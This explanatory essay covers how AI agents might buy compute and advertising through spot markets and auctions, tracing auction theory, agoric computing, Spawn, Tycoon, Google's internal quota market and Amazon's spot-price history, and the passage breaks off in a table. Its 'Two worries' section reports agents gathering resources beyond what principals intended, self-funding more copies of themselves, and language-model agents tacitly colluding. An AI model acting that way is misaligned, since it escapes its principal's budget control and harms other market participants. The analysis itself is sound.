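# Spot markets and online advertising auctions as ways for AI systems to acquire computing power and other resources

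## How spot markets and advertising auctions work, and where an AI buyer fits

A spot market is a market for immediate delivery at a price that moves with supply and demand. Electricity and oil trade this way, and so does compute, the processing power that people rent or own to run programs, which is usually priced per hour of a given chip. An online advertising auction sells the chance to show a message to one person who is loading a web page or typing a search. Both markets run almost entirely on software and accept very small orders, so an AI agent could plausibly obtain resources through them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, which may include accounts and money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

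### An hour on a chip, a moment of attention

A cloud company owns more machines than its customers are using at any given moment, and it can rent out the idle ones cheaply if it keeps the right to take them back. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, calls these rentals spot instances. According to AWS's *Spot Instances*, the customer pays less than the fixed "on-demand" price and gets a two-minute warning before AWS reclaims the machine. Taking a machine back before the customer's job has ended is called preemption. According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions*, this can happen when AWS needs the capacity, when the price rises above a maximum the customer set, or when a condition in the customer's request no longer holds. AWS warns that setting a maximum leads to more frequent interruptions.

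Spot machines therefore suit work that can stop and start again, such as data analysis. If a program runs for nine hours without saving its progress and then loses its machine, the buyer may have paid for nothing useful.

AWS now sets spot prices itself and adjusts them gradually as long-term supply and demand change. Under the older rules in AWS's *How Spot Instances Work*, a page archived in January 2017, customers bid for a machine and could lose it when the spot price rose above their bid.

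Hoy, Immorlica and Lucier (2016), in *On-demand or Spot?*, argue that on-demand and spot markets coexist because customers differ in how much they dislike uncertainty. In standard theory, a customer who is indifferent to risk buys wherever the expected price is lower, which is usually the spot market. But a firm with a fixed computing budget would probably rather spend all of it every month than spend double in half the months and nothing in the rest. In their model, cautious customers pay the fixed on-demand price and the others bid for the remaining capacity. An AI agent would presumably divide its purchases in the same way, depending on how heavily its instructions penalise a late job compared with an expensive one.

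The advertising market sells impressions, each of which is one showing of one advertisement to one person. Most display advertising, such as banners on web pages, is sold through real-time bidding, in which an automated auction sells each impression while the page loads. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. The publisher's software sends out a request with the visitor's device type, location and identifier and some details of the page. An exchange forwards the request to bidding platforms that work for advertisers, and each platform decides whether to bid and how much. The exchange picks a winner based on price and its own policy rules, then returns the advertisement. The whole process takes under a tenth of a second. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, more than 90% of display spending went through real-time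 bidding in 2022, and Google's display network alone accounts for about 24 billion impressions a day. Search engines run a related auction for places beside their results.

An ad impression or a machine-hour becomes worthless to the seller moments later if nobody buys it, so sellers of both have reason to let software find a price quickly.

### Who pays what

The simplest auctions sell one item to the highest bidder. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

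The change alters what a sensible bidder does. Suppose an item is worth $5 to a bidder in a second-price auction. Its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Lowering the bid to $4 matters only if the best rival bid lies between $4 and $5, and then the bidder loses an item it could have bought at a profit. Raising the bid to $6 matters only if the best rival bid lies between $5 and $6, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding exactly $5 does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Economists call such rules a truthful mechanism because no bidder gains by misstating what the item is worth to it.

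A first-price auction is not truthful, because a bidder who offers its full value of $5 makes no profit even when it wins. It therefore offers less, which is called bid shading. How much less depends on what its rivals will bid. In advertising this is mostly guesswork, because bidding software often lacks information about its rivals' values or even their number, as *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes.

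The economist William Vickrey showed in the early 1960s that the best-known auction formats bring the seller the same expected revenue under certain conditions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary of his result in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), bidders must be rational, be neutral about risk, and have purely private values, meaning that what the item is worth to one bidder has nothing to do with what it is worth to another. Under these conditions, first-price rules earn the seller no more on average, even though the winner pays its full bid, because bidders shade their bids below what the item is worth to them.

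Real markets break those conditions in several ways. Bidders who are all estimating the same unknown value face the "winner's curse", in which the most optimistic bidder wins and loses money. Advertisers commonly give a bidding platform a fixed budget and judge it by return on investment, the ratio of profit to cost. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* calculates that, with such bidders, second-price auctions earn the seller more than first-price auctions. This has some practical relevance because the major exchanges mostly ran second-price auctions until about 2019 and have since moved to first-price ones.

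Sellers can also set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. In a second-price auction with bids of $5 and $2, a reserve of $4 raises the winner's payment from $2 to $4. If the seller hides the reserve, the winner cannot tell whether the $4 came from a rival's bid or the seller's reserve. Advertisers complained about this before the exchanges changed format, and hidden reserves also come up in research on Amazon's spot prices.

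### Three GPU-hours and five bidders

Sellers of compute usually offer many identical units. For example, a seller might have three hours to sell on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most modern AI systems. Five bidders each want one hour, and they bid $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1.

The three highest bids win. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price per unit, which in the version most common in theory is the highest losing bid. Here that is $2, so the three winners pay $2 each and the seller collects $6. With only one hour for sale, this would be an ordinary second-price auction. As in that auction, a bidder who wants a single hour may as well bid what the hour is worth to it, because its bid doesn't affect the price it pays if it wins.

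Under pay-your-bid rules, which economists call a discriminatory auction, the same bids would bring in $5 + $4 + $3 = $12. But the $5 bidder would soon notice that $2.01 was enough to win and would cut its next bid. If all three winners knew what the losers would offer, they would bid just over $2 and the seller would again collect about $6. In practice they have to guess, and a bidder that values the hour at $4 will sometimes guess too low and lose it to one that values it at $2.

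Software can learn to guess better, but it gives up some earnings while it learns. Potfer and Perchet (2025), in *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization*, measure this loss as "regret", the gap between what the bidder earned over a series of *T* auctions and what the best fixed bids would have earned. They consider a bidder who sees only its own winnings and the price it paid. For a buyer of one unit, regret is zero under uniform pricing, because bidding its true value is already the best strategy. Under pay-your-bid rules, regret grows roughly as *T* to the power of two thirds, so a thousandfold increase in the number of auctions multiplies the total loss by about a hundred. Part of the difference arises because a uniform price sometimes reveals a rival's bid, while a pay-your-bid price is just the bidder's own offer. The advantage of uniform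 pricing shrinks for buyers of many units, and in the worst case Potfer and Perchet find the same growth rate under both formats.

Two complications matter to anyone buying compute. The first is which bid sets the price. *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints* (2024) notes that wholesale electricity and treasury markets often use the lowest winning bid, which is $3 in the example. The seller collects $9 if no bidder changes its bid, but the $3 bidder now sets its own price and so has an incentive to bid less.

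The other complication arises when a bidder wants several units. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) explains that uniform pricing then stops being truthful, although the bid for the first unit stays honest. Using the same five bids, suppose one buyer values a first hour at $5, a second at $4 and a third at $3, while two other bidders offer $2 and $1. If the large buyer bids honestly, it wins all three hours at $2 each, for a gain of $12 − $6 = $6. If it drops its third bid, the $2 bidder takes the third hour, the highest losing bid falls to $1, and the large buyer gets two hours for a gain of $9 − $2 = $7. The seller's revenue drops from $6 to $3, and one hour goes to a customer who values it less. A reserve price of $2 would remove the incentive to drop the bid, since the buyer's gain from two hours would then be only $5.

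Economists call this demand reduction. A buyer big enough to move the price can do it without a partner or a false identity. Hoy and colleagues instead assume a market so large that no single customer affects the price. In such a market, honest bidding is again the best policy for a customer who wants one machine. Whether an AI agent can influence a compute auction therefore depends a good deal on how thin the auction is.

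### Three routes for an AI agent

An AI agent with a cloud account can buy compute directly by renting machines to do its principal's work. Little about this is new, since AWS already lets customers' programs look up price histories and start or stop machines automatically. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious system, which exists only on paper. Every user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared computing power, datasets and priority in the queue. High bids would need extra approval. The equal budgets are meant to offset differences between agents, though Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly and get more out of what it wins.

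Buying advertising is an indirect way to acquire computing power. An agent pays for impressions, some of the people who see them buy something, and the agent uses the proceeds to rent machines or buy more advertising. If a thousand impressions cost $2, they have to bring in at least $2 of profit before advertising costs, or the budget shrinks with every round. The agent also needs a product to sell, but automated bidding is already routine in this industry.

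The third route is to pay another agent for its services. Yang and colleagues propose an auction platform for this, modelled on real-time bidding for advertisements. In their example, a user needs an urgent business trip to Beijing for under $3,000. The platform broadcasts the request to several "hubs", each coordinating a team of agents, then collects the hubs' offers and selects one. This resembles an advertising auction only loosely, because the hubs bid to sell their labour rather than to buy an impression. A buying agent would obtain skills or finished work without renting the machines that produce it.

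### What a purchase requires

Each of these routes requires more than a bid. The table lists the requirements for compute and advertising. Buying another agent's services involves much the same steps.

| The agent needs | For compute | For advertising | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account or identity | An account with a cloud company | An advertiser's account, often with a bidding platform | The company that opens the account |
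| Money | A card, credit or a prepaid balance | A campaign budget | The principal, a bank or a payment company |
| A seller | A provider with a free machine | A publisher with a free impression and an exchange that accepts the advertisement | The provider, the publisher or the exchange |
| A use for the thing bought | A program worth running | Something to sell | The principal, who can stop the work; for advertising, also the viewers, who can ignore it |

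Some of these refusals are harder for an agent to get around than others. A shortage of machines only delays it, since AWS keeps retrying a spot request until capacity appears, and an agent that one provider turns away may find another. A lack of money is harder to get around because every seller requires payment. The identity requirement is the least clear of the three. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that agents have no legal personhood and that it is often unclear whether the model's developer, the firm that deployed the agent or the platform's operator should be responsible for what the agent does. An account will therefore normally be in the name of a person or company, and some proposals would require sellers to check who that is.

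### Two worries

AI agents may gather more resources than their principals intended. Advertising has a mild version of this problem even without advanced AI. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes that a bidding platform may have an incentive to spend as much of the advertiser's money as it can, which is why advertisers set budgets. A budget is a good control as long as the principal is the only source of funds. It is a weaker control if the agent can earn revenue and spend it, especially on compute, which is unusually flexible because it can run more copies of the agent.

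The other worry is that agents will move prices or outcomes against everybody else. A single large buyer can do this alone through demand reduction. Several buyers may also hold prices away from the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites simulations in which agents built on language models learned to divide markets between them without being told to collude, and says that related auction settings carry similar risks. Low prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, however. In the simulations in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, standard learning algorithms moved towards the ordinary competitive outcome, and first-price revenue was lower because the bidders were maximising return on investment. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about accidents, and point to the "flash crash"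 of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that many researchers attribute to automated trading.

Research on the two markets is mostly separate. Hoy and colleagues compare the cloud market to electricity markets, while *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* draws on work about advertising and retail pricing. Some research connects the fields. Potfer is affiliated with the electricity company EDF and Perchet with the advertising company Criteo, and their theorems apply to any seller of identical units. But a result about one market is weak evidence about the other until someone has checked that the pricing rule, the bidders' aims and the size of the market are similar.

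## Programs that bid for processor time, from agoric systems to Google's internal market

Computer scientists have tried to sell processor time by auction since the 1960s, at first to people and later to programs. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described a futures market in which users bid for blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time. The price moved with demand, and more important projects got better access. In *Spawn* (1992), Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues class it as a "manual" forerunner of later computational markets.

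Several other papers of the late 1960s proposed automatic pricing for shared computers, but this work soon stopped. According to *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005), the pricing schemes were complicated for what they achieved, and most shared machines had a single owner and fairly cooperative users. Researchers concentrated on keeping the processor busy instead.

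### Escalators for sleeping programs

The idea returned in 1988 with a set of papers on "agoric" computing, named after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, imagine programs that pay for processor time, rent memory from "landlords" and charge one another for services. A frequently used program covers its rent from the fees other programs pay it, while a program that nobody uses or pays to keep eventually runs out of money and loses its space.

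Processor time is hard to auction because a program waiting for the processor is not running, so it cannot raise its bid. If the going price stays above its old bid, it waits forever. *Incentive Engineering* likens the problem to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". A first-come, first-served queue avoids the endless wait but ignores how urgent each program's work is.

Drexler and Miller's solution is to let bids rise by themselves while the programs sleep. The auction house keeps several "escalators", each of which raises the bids on it at a fixed rate, plus one that stands still and holds fixed bids. A sale then works as follows:

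1. A program that wants to run picks an escalator and an opening bid, which may be zero, and gives the auction house access to an expense account. The house can cap opening bids.
2. The house immediately withdraws enough to cover the cost of handling the bid.
3. At the start of each slice of processor time, the house compares the top bids on all the escalators and selects the highest.
4. The winner pays the second-highest bid and runs for one slice.
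5. If the winner's account cannot cover its own bid, the program does not run. The house moves it to the stationary escalator, with a bid equal to whatever money it has left.

Suppose a slice has been selling for about 10 cents. A program that bids zero will wait about ten slices on an escalator rising by 1 cent per slice, and about five on one rising by 2 cents. If it bids zero again after each run, it gets roughly a tenth of the processor's time in the first case and a fifth in the second. In general the share is about *R*/*P*, where *R* is the rise per slice and *P* is the price. An opening bid of 4 cents on the slower escalator saves four slices of waiting, so the auction house records it as a zero bid placed four slices earlier. The house never has to update its recorded bids, because the bid with the earliest recorded time on each escalator is always the highest.

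Programs that can wait for processor time pay less by raising their bids slowly. Because prices fluctuate, a slowly rising bid tends to miss the sharp peaks and win when prices are low. A fast-rising bid wins almost at once, at whatever the price is then.

Every bid on a moving escalator eventually wins if the market price has a ceiling. Drexler and Miller expect such a ceiling in an open system, because high prices would lead owners to add processors. Where demand does not respond to price, the cap on opening bids serves the same purpose, because once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past the cap, no new bid can overtake it. A program with no strategy of its own can bid zero on the fastest escalator every time. If all programs do this, they run in turn, much as they would without a market.

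The expense accounts matter as much as the auction. When one program requests a service from another, it passes on access to its account, which the second program uses to pay for processor time. The first program can limit its risk by opening a new account with a fixed sum, but the work may stop unfinished if that sum runs out. The same is true when a principal gives an AI agent a prepaid balance.

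### Spawn and its branching budgets

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built Spawn, a working market for time on workstations that sat idle for much of the day. Waldspurger and colleagues describe their system as the first implementation of a distributed computational economy. The owner of an idle workstation ran a program that auctioned the next slice of time, usually a minute in the experiments, and the winning program had the machine to itself. In these sealed-bid, second-price auctions, the winner paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if no other program bid. A program already running could keep the machine as long as it paid the going price.

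A large program in Spawn was organized as a tree. A manager on the user's workstation started managers on other machines, and those managers could start more. Money flowed from parent to child. Each manager set how much of its income to keep and how to divide the rest among its children, but it could not create or destroy money.

Suppose the top manager receives $16 a minute and splits it equally between two branches, each of which funds four tasks, so each task has $2 a minute to spend. If a one-minute slice of processor time costs $2, all eight tasks can run. If the price doubles, the same income pays for only about four machines. The program's size therefore adjusts to the price of processor time without a central scheduler. The Worms project, an earlier experiment on Xerox machines, used programs that copied themselves onto any idle computer they could find. Spawn's programs spread in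 a similar way, but their income limited how far.

In Spawn, two branches of the same program could bid against each other and push up the price that one of them paid. Spawn therefore let a manager declare certain users or groups "friendly", and the auction ignored friendly bids when it set the price. Separate users could presumably have used the same setting to keep prices down for one another.

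Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn with Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many random trials and so divide easily among machines. On networks of up to nine workstations, Spawn completed about 10% fewer trials than the same machines would have on their own. Using two-minute slices of processor time reduced the loss to 7.6%. Most of the loss came from detailed record-keeping and from loading every program from a single file server. When several programs competed, each got processor time roughly in proportion to its funding.

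In these tests, Spawn's market worked with tolerable overhead on a small network with artificial competition. The tests provide little evidence of whether people wanted it. Human administrators negotiated how much money each user received, although some users could earn more by selling time on their own workstations. Spawn also had no real defence against forged currency.

Regev and Nisan (1998) later implemented several types of auction in a market called POPCORN and concluded that their analysis and simulations supported using them. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, a position paper, proposed that programs that travel between computers should buy resources from their hosts and sell services to users and other agents. Present-day self-funding agents attempt something similar, but in that proposal the hosts' revenue would go to users, who would spend it on launching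 more agents.

### Tycoon's proportional shares

Tycoon, which HP Labs developed in 2004, did away with the single winner. Every bidder gets a part of the machine equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. A user deposits some money and states how long it should last, and the bid is the deposit divided by that time. With three bidders on one machine, the calculation looks like this:

| Bidder | Deposit | Time it should last | Bid per minute | Share of the machine |
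|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | 10 minutes | $3 | 3/6 = 50% |
| B | $20 | 10 minutes | $2 | 2/6 = 33% |
| C | $50 | 50 minutes | $1 | 1/6 = 17% |

If C becomes busy, it can tell the machine to spend its $50 over 10 minutes instead of 50. Its bid rises to $5 a minute, the total rises to $10, and C gets half the machine, while A falls to 30% and B to 20%. A bidder that uses only half its share pays half its bid. Those that use their full shares all pay the same price per unit.

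Tycoon recalculates bids every ten seconds. Because spending reduces a user's deposit, the bid of someone who runs programs all the time gradually shrinks. In *Tycoon*, Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues (2004) gave two users identical deposits, and the one who started 400 seconds later got 75% of the cluster. People who use Tycoon sparingly therefore get a larger share when they do run programs, even if they never adjust a bid.

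The prototype ran on 22 machines in California and England. It slowed programs that mainly used the processor by less than 5%, and programs that made many requests to the operating system by up to 10%. The slowdown was greatest when many programs read from disk at once. In one test, a user rendering film frames saw that the job would finish late and cut the spending period from 30,000 seconds to 300. The work sped up within about twenty seconds. The prototype's market covered only processor time, not memory or disks.

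Users with many machines to choose from could leave the bidding to a software agent. Suppose two machines are equally useful, and other users are bidding $1 on the first and $4 on the second. An agent that spends $4 on the first gets four fifths of it. If it bids $2 on each instead, it gets two thirds of the first and one third of the second, the equivalent of one whole machine. Lai and colleagues give a formula for the best split over any number of machines. An agent using it stops adding money to a machine once the next dollar would buy more elsewhere. The user still has to state how useful each machine is.

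An earlier design by Lai, Huberman and Fine (2004), also in a paper called *Tycoon*, went somewhat further. Its "parent agent", given $700 to spend over 100 minutes on seven machines, would budget $1 per machine per minute, then shut down copies of the program that made poor progress for their cost and try other machines at random.

In their simulations, a hundred users shared ten machines and could attach a priority to each task. When priorities were free, selfish users gave every task the highest one, and as the machines filled up, the value of the work finished on time fell to zero. The value stayed high when users had to pay for priority out of a limited income. But the simulated users all followed a sensible budgeting formula, so getting the same result in practice depends on real users or their agents budgeting about as well.

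Tycoon's rule is not a truthful mechanism. A user who is alone on a machine gets all of it for the smallest possible bid. Lai and colleagues rejected a truthful alternative partly because it took much longer to compute.

### Google's budget dollars

The largest of these experiments took place inside Google, which had been manually setting each engineering team's quotas for processor capacity, memory and disk in each computing cluster. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe a market that let teams trade these quotas.

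Teams received "budget dollars", an internal currency, and could buy from and sell to one another or the company. A bid listed one or more bundles the team would accept, such as a certain amount of processor capacity, memory and disk in either of two clusters, and the most the team would pay. Google then ran a clock auction. In an ordinary clock auction, the auctioneer announces prices, the bidders state what they want at those prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of anything in excess demand until demand no longer exceeds supply. In Google's version, simple programs called proxies bid in place of the teams. Each proxy picked the cheapest bundle its team would accept, or nothing if every bundle cost more than the team's limit.

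In a simple example, two clusters have ten units of capacity each, priced at $1.00 per unit in the east and $1.20 in the west. Team A wants six units in either cluster, and team B wants six in the east only. Both teams' proxies first bid for the east, so demand there is twelve units. The east's price rises to $1.15, but it is still the cheaper cluster, so neither proxy changes its bid. When the price reaches $1.30, team A's proxy switches to the west. Neither cluster now has excess demand, so the auction ends, with A paying 6 × $1.20 = $7.20 and B paying 6 × $1.30 = $7.80. Google did not need to know in advance which team could move easily.

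Google ran six auctions over several months, with about 100 bidders and 100 resources, and calculating the results took a few minutes. Prices rose in crowded clusters, and some teams moved to emptier ones. Several large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and left. Others paid a heavy premium to keep growing where they were. Stokely and colleagues attribute this to the engineering work that moving would have required.

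The experiment had no comparison group that would show how much of this was due to the auction itself. Google set a reserve price for each resource by multiplying its cost by a factor that rose with how heavily teams were already using it. The auctions therefore started with high prices in crowded clusters and low prices in empty ones. A fixed price list with the same differences might have moved many of the same teams.

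Bidders learned quickly, and over three auctions the median gap between what winners had bid and what they paid fell from about 0.9% to 0.09%. In the early auctions, some teams bid very low, hoping that nobody else would compete for Google's spare capacity. Some sellers set very low minimum prices because they trusted other bidders to push the price up. Teams also began to look for ways to profit by buying in one auction and selling in a later one. Google responded by redesigning its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding.

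### Why these markets stayed rare

By 2005, researchers had worked on such systems for 17 years. According to *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (2005), they had produced none that anybody could buy or download. The people who built the systems had several explanations.

Lai and colleagues blamed the bidding in earlier systems, which made users either bid often or wait a long time for resources, when most people just wanted to start a program and forget about it. Shneidman and colleagues thought the bidding interface was the most important factor in whether people accepted a market. They also pointed to the harder problem that users often don't know what to bid, such as how much four hours of processor time are worth a week before a conference deadline. Users also have to guess in advance how much processor time and memory a job will need. If they guess too low, the purchase may be useless,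 and if they guess too high, they are more likely to lose to somebody who asked for less.

Almost all these markets ran on play money. If a currency buys nothing outside the system, the owner of a spare machine has little reason to earn it. Such currencies were also hard to manage. Heavy users ran out, hoarders took money out of circulation, and each new user's starting balance caused some inflation. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money. They expected researchers to object to losing a machine to a richer group, but noted that research grants already have a similar effect.

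Prices that follow demand are also hard to plan around. A web server needs enough capacity to answer its visitors whether the price is high or low. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* proposes auctioning reserved shares of a machine for a fixed period. This makes the supply predictable, but some reserved capacity will sit unused. A user who saves up credits could also buy everything at once and shut out the others. Administrators can prevent this by moving credits from users who have many to users who have few, but this weakens the incentive to save.

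Finally, the owners of a market have to say who should get the machine when not everyone can have it, while a queue or a lottery lets everybody avoid arguing about it. Shneidman and colleagues found that the researchers who would have used a market did not agree on this. Some might want the most valuable work to go first, while others might favour small experiments or groups that usually lose out.

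### What a capable agent would change

Software already did much of the bidding in these systems. Spawn's programs left the auctions to a separate component on each machine. Tycoon's agent divided the user's budget, and users could make one deposit and leave it alone. The history therefore only partly supports the argument that the systems came too early, and that AI agents can now do the bidding people disliked. If the chore of bidding had been the main obstacle, these systems should have spread further than they did.

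A more capable agent would probably help most with prediction. Before buying, it could run a small sample of a job to measure how much memory the job needs, and compare past prices. It could also translate a request in ordinary language into the bundles that Google's teams had to specify by hand. Valuing the job is harder. An agent that can read its principal's calendar may guess from a deadline that tonight's run is urgent, which improves on a fixed weight for each machine, but the principal must still say, at least roughly, how much money the deadline is worth.

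Prices might stay unpredictable even if each agent forecasts well. Waldspurger and colleagues warned that human economies may owe some of their stability to the variety of people in them. Programs decide much faster than people and may be more alike, and studies of such systems had found large swings and chaotic behaviour. If many agents built on the same model see the same cheap cluster, they may all move there at once and drive up its price.

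Fixing a worthless currency takes real money, which Amazon later charged in its public auction of spare servers, rather than better bidding. An agent also can't decide who should get the machine when two principals both have urgent work. Using agents may make that question more pressing, since Google's teams began looking for trading profits after only a few auctions, and software that searches for them all day would presumably find them sooner.

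A budget is a weaker control when the bidder can also earn money, as some early systems allowed. In the simplest versions of Spawn and Tycoon, administrators decided how much each user could spend, and no program could grow beyond its allowance however well it bid. But both systems could also let users earn money by selling capacity. Lai and colleagues preferred this arrangement because it encourages owners to offer machines that others want.

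## Amazon's spot market for spare servers

Amazon opened its spot market in December 2009 and charged real money, unlike most of the research systems before it. ITPro's *Amazon opens EC2 up to auction-style payments* quotes Peter De Santis, who ran Amazon's server-rental service EC2, saying customers had asked for extra capacity "even if only for a few hours at a time". Customers bid for the spare capacity until November 2017, when Amazon changed the rules. Outsiders saved the market's published prices almost from the first day, so it is the best-documented public market for compute.

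### The rules from 2009 to 2017

A customer picked a type of machine and a location and stated the most it would pay per hour. The rental then worked as follows:

1. If the customer's maximum was at or above the current spot price, the machine started. Otherwise the request waited.
2. The customer paid the spot price at the start of each hour, not its own maximum.
3. The machine ran until the customer stopped it or the spot price rose above the maximum.
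4. If Amazon took the machine back, the unfinished hour was free. A customer who stopped early paid for the full hour.

Suppose a customer sets a maximum of 15 cents an hour and the spot price is 10 cents. After two hours and twenty minutes, the price jumps to 16 cents. The customer pays 20 cents for the two full hours, gets the last twenty minutes free and loses any unsaved work.

Amazon said that the price followed supply and demand, which suggested a uniform-price auction, but it did not disclose the exact rule. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2013) gives the highest losing bid as one rule that would fit Amazon's description. *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing* (Wolski, Krintz and colleagues, 2018) states that winners paid the lowest winning bid. Each machine type had its own market in each zone (roughly a single data centre),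 so some markets were probably thin despite Amazon's size.

Software could have exploited the free unfinished hour to get computing time without paying. In the first half of 2010, the price never changed within 60 minutes of the previous change, or between 90 and 120 minutes after it. If a customer bid exactly the current price 31 minutes after a change, there was about a 50% chance that the next change would come in the second half of the rental's first hour. If the price rose, the rental ended and cost nothing. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues calculate that this strategy would have worked about a quarter of the time and yielded 45 free minutes on average. By February 2011, Amazon had made the timing of price changes in its Virginia region almost unpredictable, which closed the loophole there.

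### A hidden reserve price

Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues suspected that customers' bids seldom set the price. They analysed 64 price histories up to July 2010, covering eight machine types in four regions under two operating systems. For each possible bid, they calculated the "availability", the share of time that the spot price was at or below that bid. If the price was at or below 40 cents on 30 days out of 100, a standing bid of 40 cents had an availability of 30%.

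Availability rose in a straight line through a narrow band of prices, usually to 95% or more, and then the slope changed sharply. A customer who bid just above the band could therefore keep a machine almost all the time. When the researchers divided each price by the on-demand price of the same machine, the lines for different Linux machines in California, Ireland and Singapore largely coincided, while Virginia had its own price band.

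Independent customers are unlikely to have produced this pattern. They would have had to bid in the same proportions for different machines on different continents, and many would have had to bid inside the band even though paying slightly more would have bought a much more reliable machine. A conspiracy is hardly more plausible, because it would have needed a large share of all 64 markets, and Amazon required approval for purchases of more than 100 spot machines. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues think it more likely that Amazon's software moved a hidden reserve price at random within the band, whatever customers bid.

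They also built a model that generates similar prices. It needs a floor, a ceiling and one rule:

next price change = −0.7 × last price change + random noise

Because of the minus sign, a smaller fall tends to follow each rise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.39 times the width of the band, and the model draws it again if the new price would leave the band or equal the old one. Suppose the band runs from 40 to 45 cents and the price has just risen from 41 to 43. The rule lowers it by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 cents, to 41.6, and the noise typically moves it by up to about 2 cents either way. The 0.7 comes from eight Windows price histories in the Singapore region. It fitted well except for the smallest machine, where 0.5 worked better and the researchers could not find out why.

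Other tests supported the hypothesis. Use of three IBM clouds followed a clear weekly cycle, but the spot prices the researchers compared with it did not. If real bids had sometimes pushed the price above the reserve, the average price should have been above the middle of the band, but in the eight Windows histories it was slightly below. The researchers also simulated an auction using records of real computing jobs. A fixed reserve price produced jagged availability curves, while a randomly moving one reproduced the straight line and the bend under each of three assumptions about how customers bid.

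Averaged over the 64 histories, the price was above the band only 2% of the time. The researchers conclude that an artificial process mainly determined the price the other 98% of the time. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told DCD, a data-centre trade magazine, that 98% of the price histories were consistent with an artificial algorithm. This differs somewhat from the paper's claim, which is about the share of time.

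None of this proves what Amazon's software did. The researchers saw prices, but not bids, the number of spare machines or Amazon's code, and a formula that reproduces a price history need not be the one that generated it. They also assumed that prices above the band reflected real demand. *Fixed and Market Pricing for Cloud Services* (Abhishek, Kash and Key, 2017) suggests that a varying supply of spot machines could explain the prices equally well, though this would not obviously make the lines coincide across continents. In a 2011 conference version of the study, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues "find" that bids usually did not drive prices, but in the 2013 version they write more cautiously that the findings "suggest" it.

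The band disappeared in October 2011, a few days after the paper was first accepted for publication. The new prices looked like those of an auction with a constant minimum price. The researchers took the sudden change as further evidence that the earlier prices had been artificial.

Sellers have ordinary reasons to use a reserve price, such as keeping on-demand customers from moving to spot machines that cost almost nothing. The researchers speculate that changing the price at random also stopped customers from becoming complacent and hid periods of low demand, which might have helped Amazon's share price. Agmon Ben-Yehuda told DCD that she objected to Amazon attributing its prices to supply and demand, since people based research and economic plans on that claim. She did not object to the reserve price itself.

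### Bidding too much and asking for too little

Customers who wanted to keep their machines learned to bid far more than the machines were worth. Because they paid the spot price rather than their bid, a very high bid usually cost nothing extra. MailChannels, an email company, explained on its blog that such a bid could secure cheap capacity 24 hours a day.

Bidding very high to avoid interruption works badly when several such bids compete for too few machines. In September 2011, customers noticed a spot price of $999.99 an hour. According to *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market* (Miller, 2011), a sudden rise in demand had used up the spare machines of one type, and the price rose to $999.99 because one customer had placed several bids at that level to avoid interruption.

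Suppose Amazon has four spare machines and receives three protective bids of $999.99, one of 50 cents and one of 30 cents. The highest losing bid is 30 cents, so all four winners pay 30 cents. If on-demand customers then take two of the machines, the highest losing bid becomes the third $999.99 bid, and the two remaining winners each pay $999.99.

A customer who saves 70 cents an hour by using a spot server instead of a $1-an-hour on-demand machine would need about 1,400 hours, or two months, to recover the cost of one hour at that price. An AI agent that raises its maximum bid to protect a job has therefore authorised spending its principal's money up to that amount, even if it expects to pay much less.

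Amazon's Dave Ward advised customers to write programs that could handle interruptions instead of relying on bids. Smaller price spikes were common by then. Jonathan Boutelle of Slideshare wrote in December 2011 that the spot price of almost every class of server had exceeded ten times the retail price in recent months. Steve Fox, who ran the AWS reseller AutoScalr, described the bidding to DCD as a "game of chicken" and said that Amazon eventually capped prices at ten times the on-demand price.

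Amazon may have caused some of the spikes. In January 2016, the price of one machine type in California rose from about 31 cents to $2 and then to about $22, where it stayed for more than three hours. Wolski and colleagues speculate that Amazon had set a hidden reserve price so high that nobody would rent the machine. Customers bidding up to a cap could also produce a high, flat price, and the price history alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

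A large customer can also gain by asking for fewer machines than it wants, which is the demand reduction described earlier. Suppose Amazon has two servers to sell and the highest losing bid sets the price. Customer A values each server at $10, and customer B wants one, which it values at $6.

| | A bids for both | A bids for one |
|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $6 | $0 |
| A's gain | 2 × ($10 − $6) = $8 | $10 |
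| B's gain | $0 | $6 |
| Seller's revenue | $12 | $0 |
| Total value of the servers to their users | $20 | $16 |

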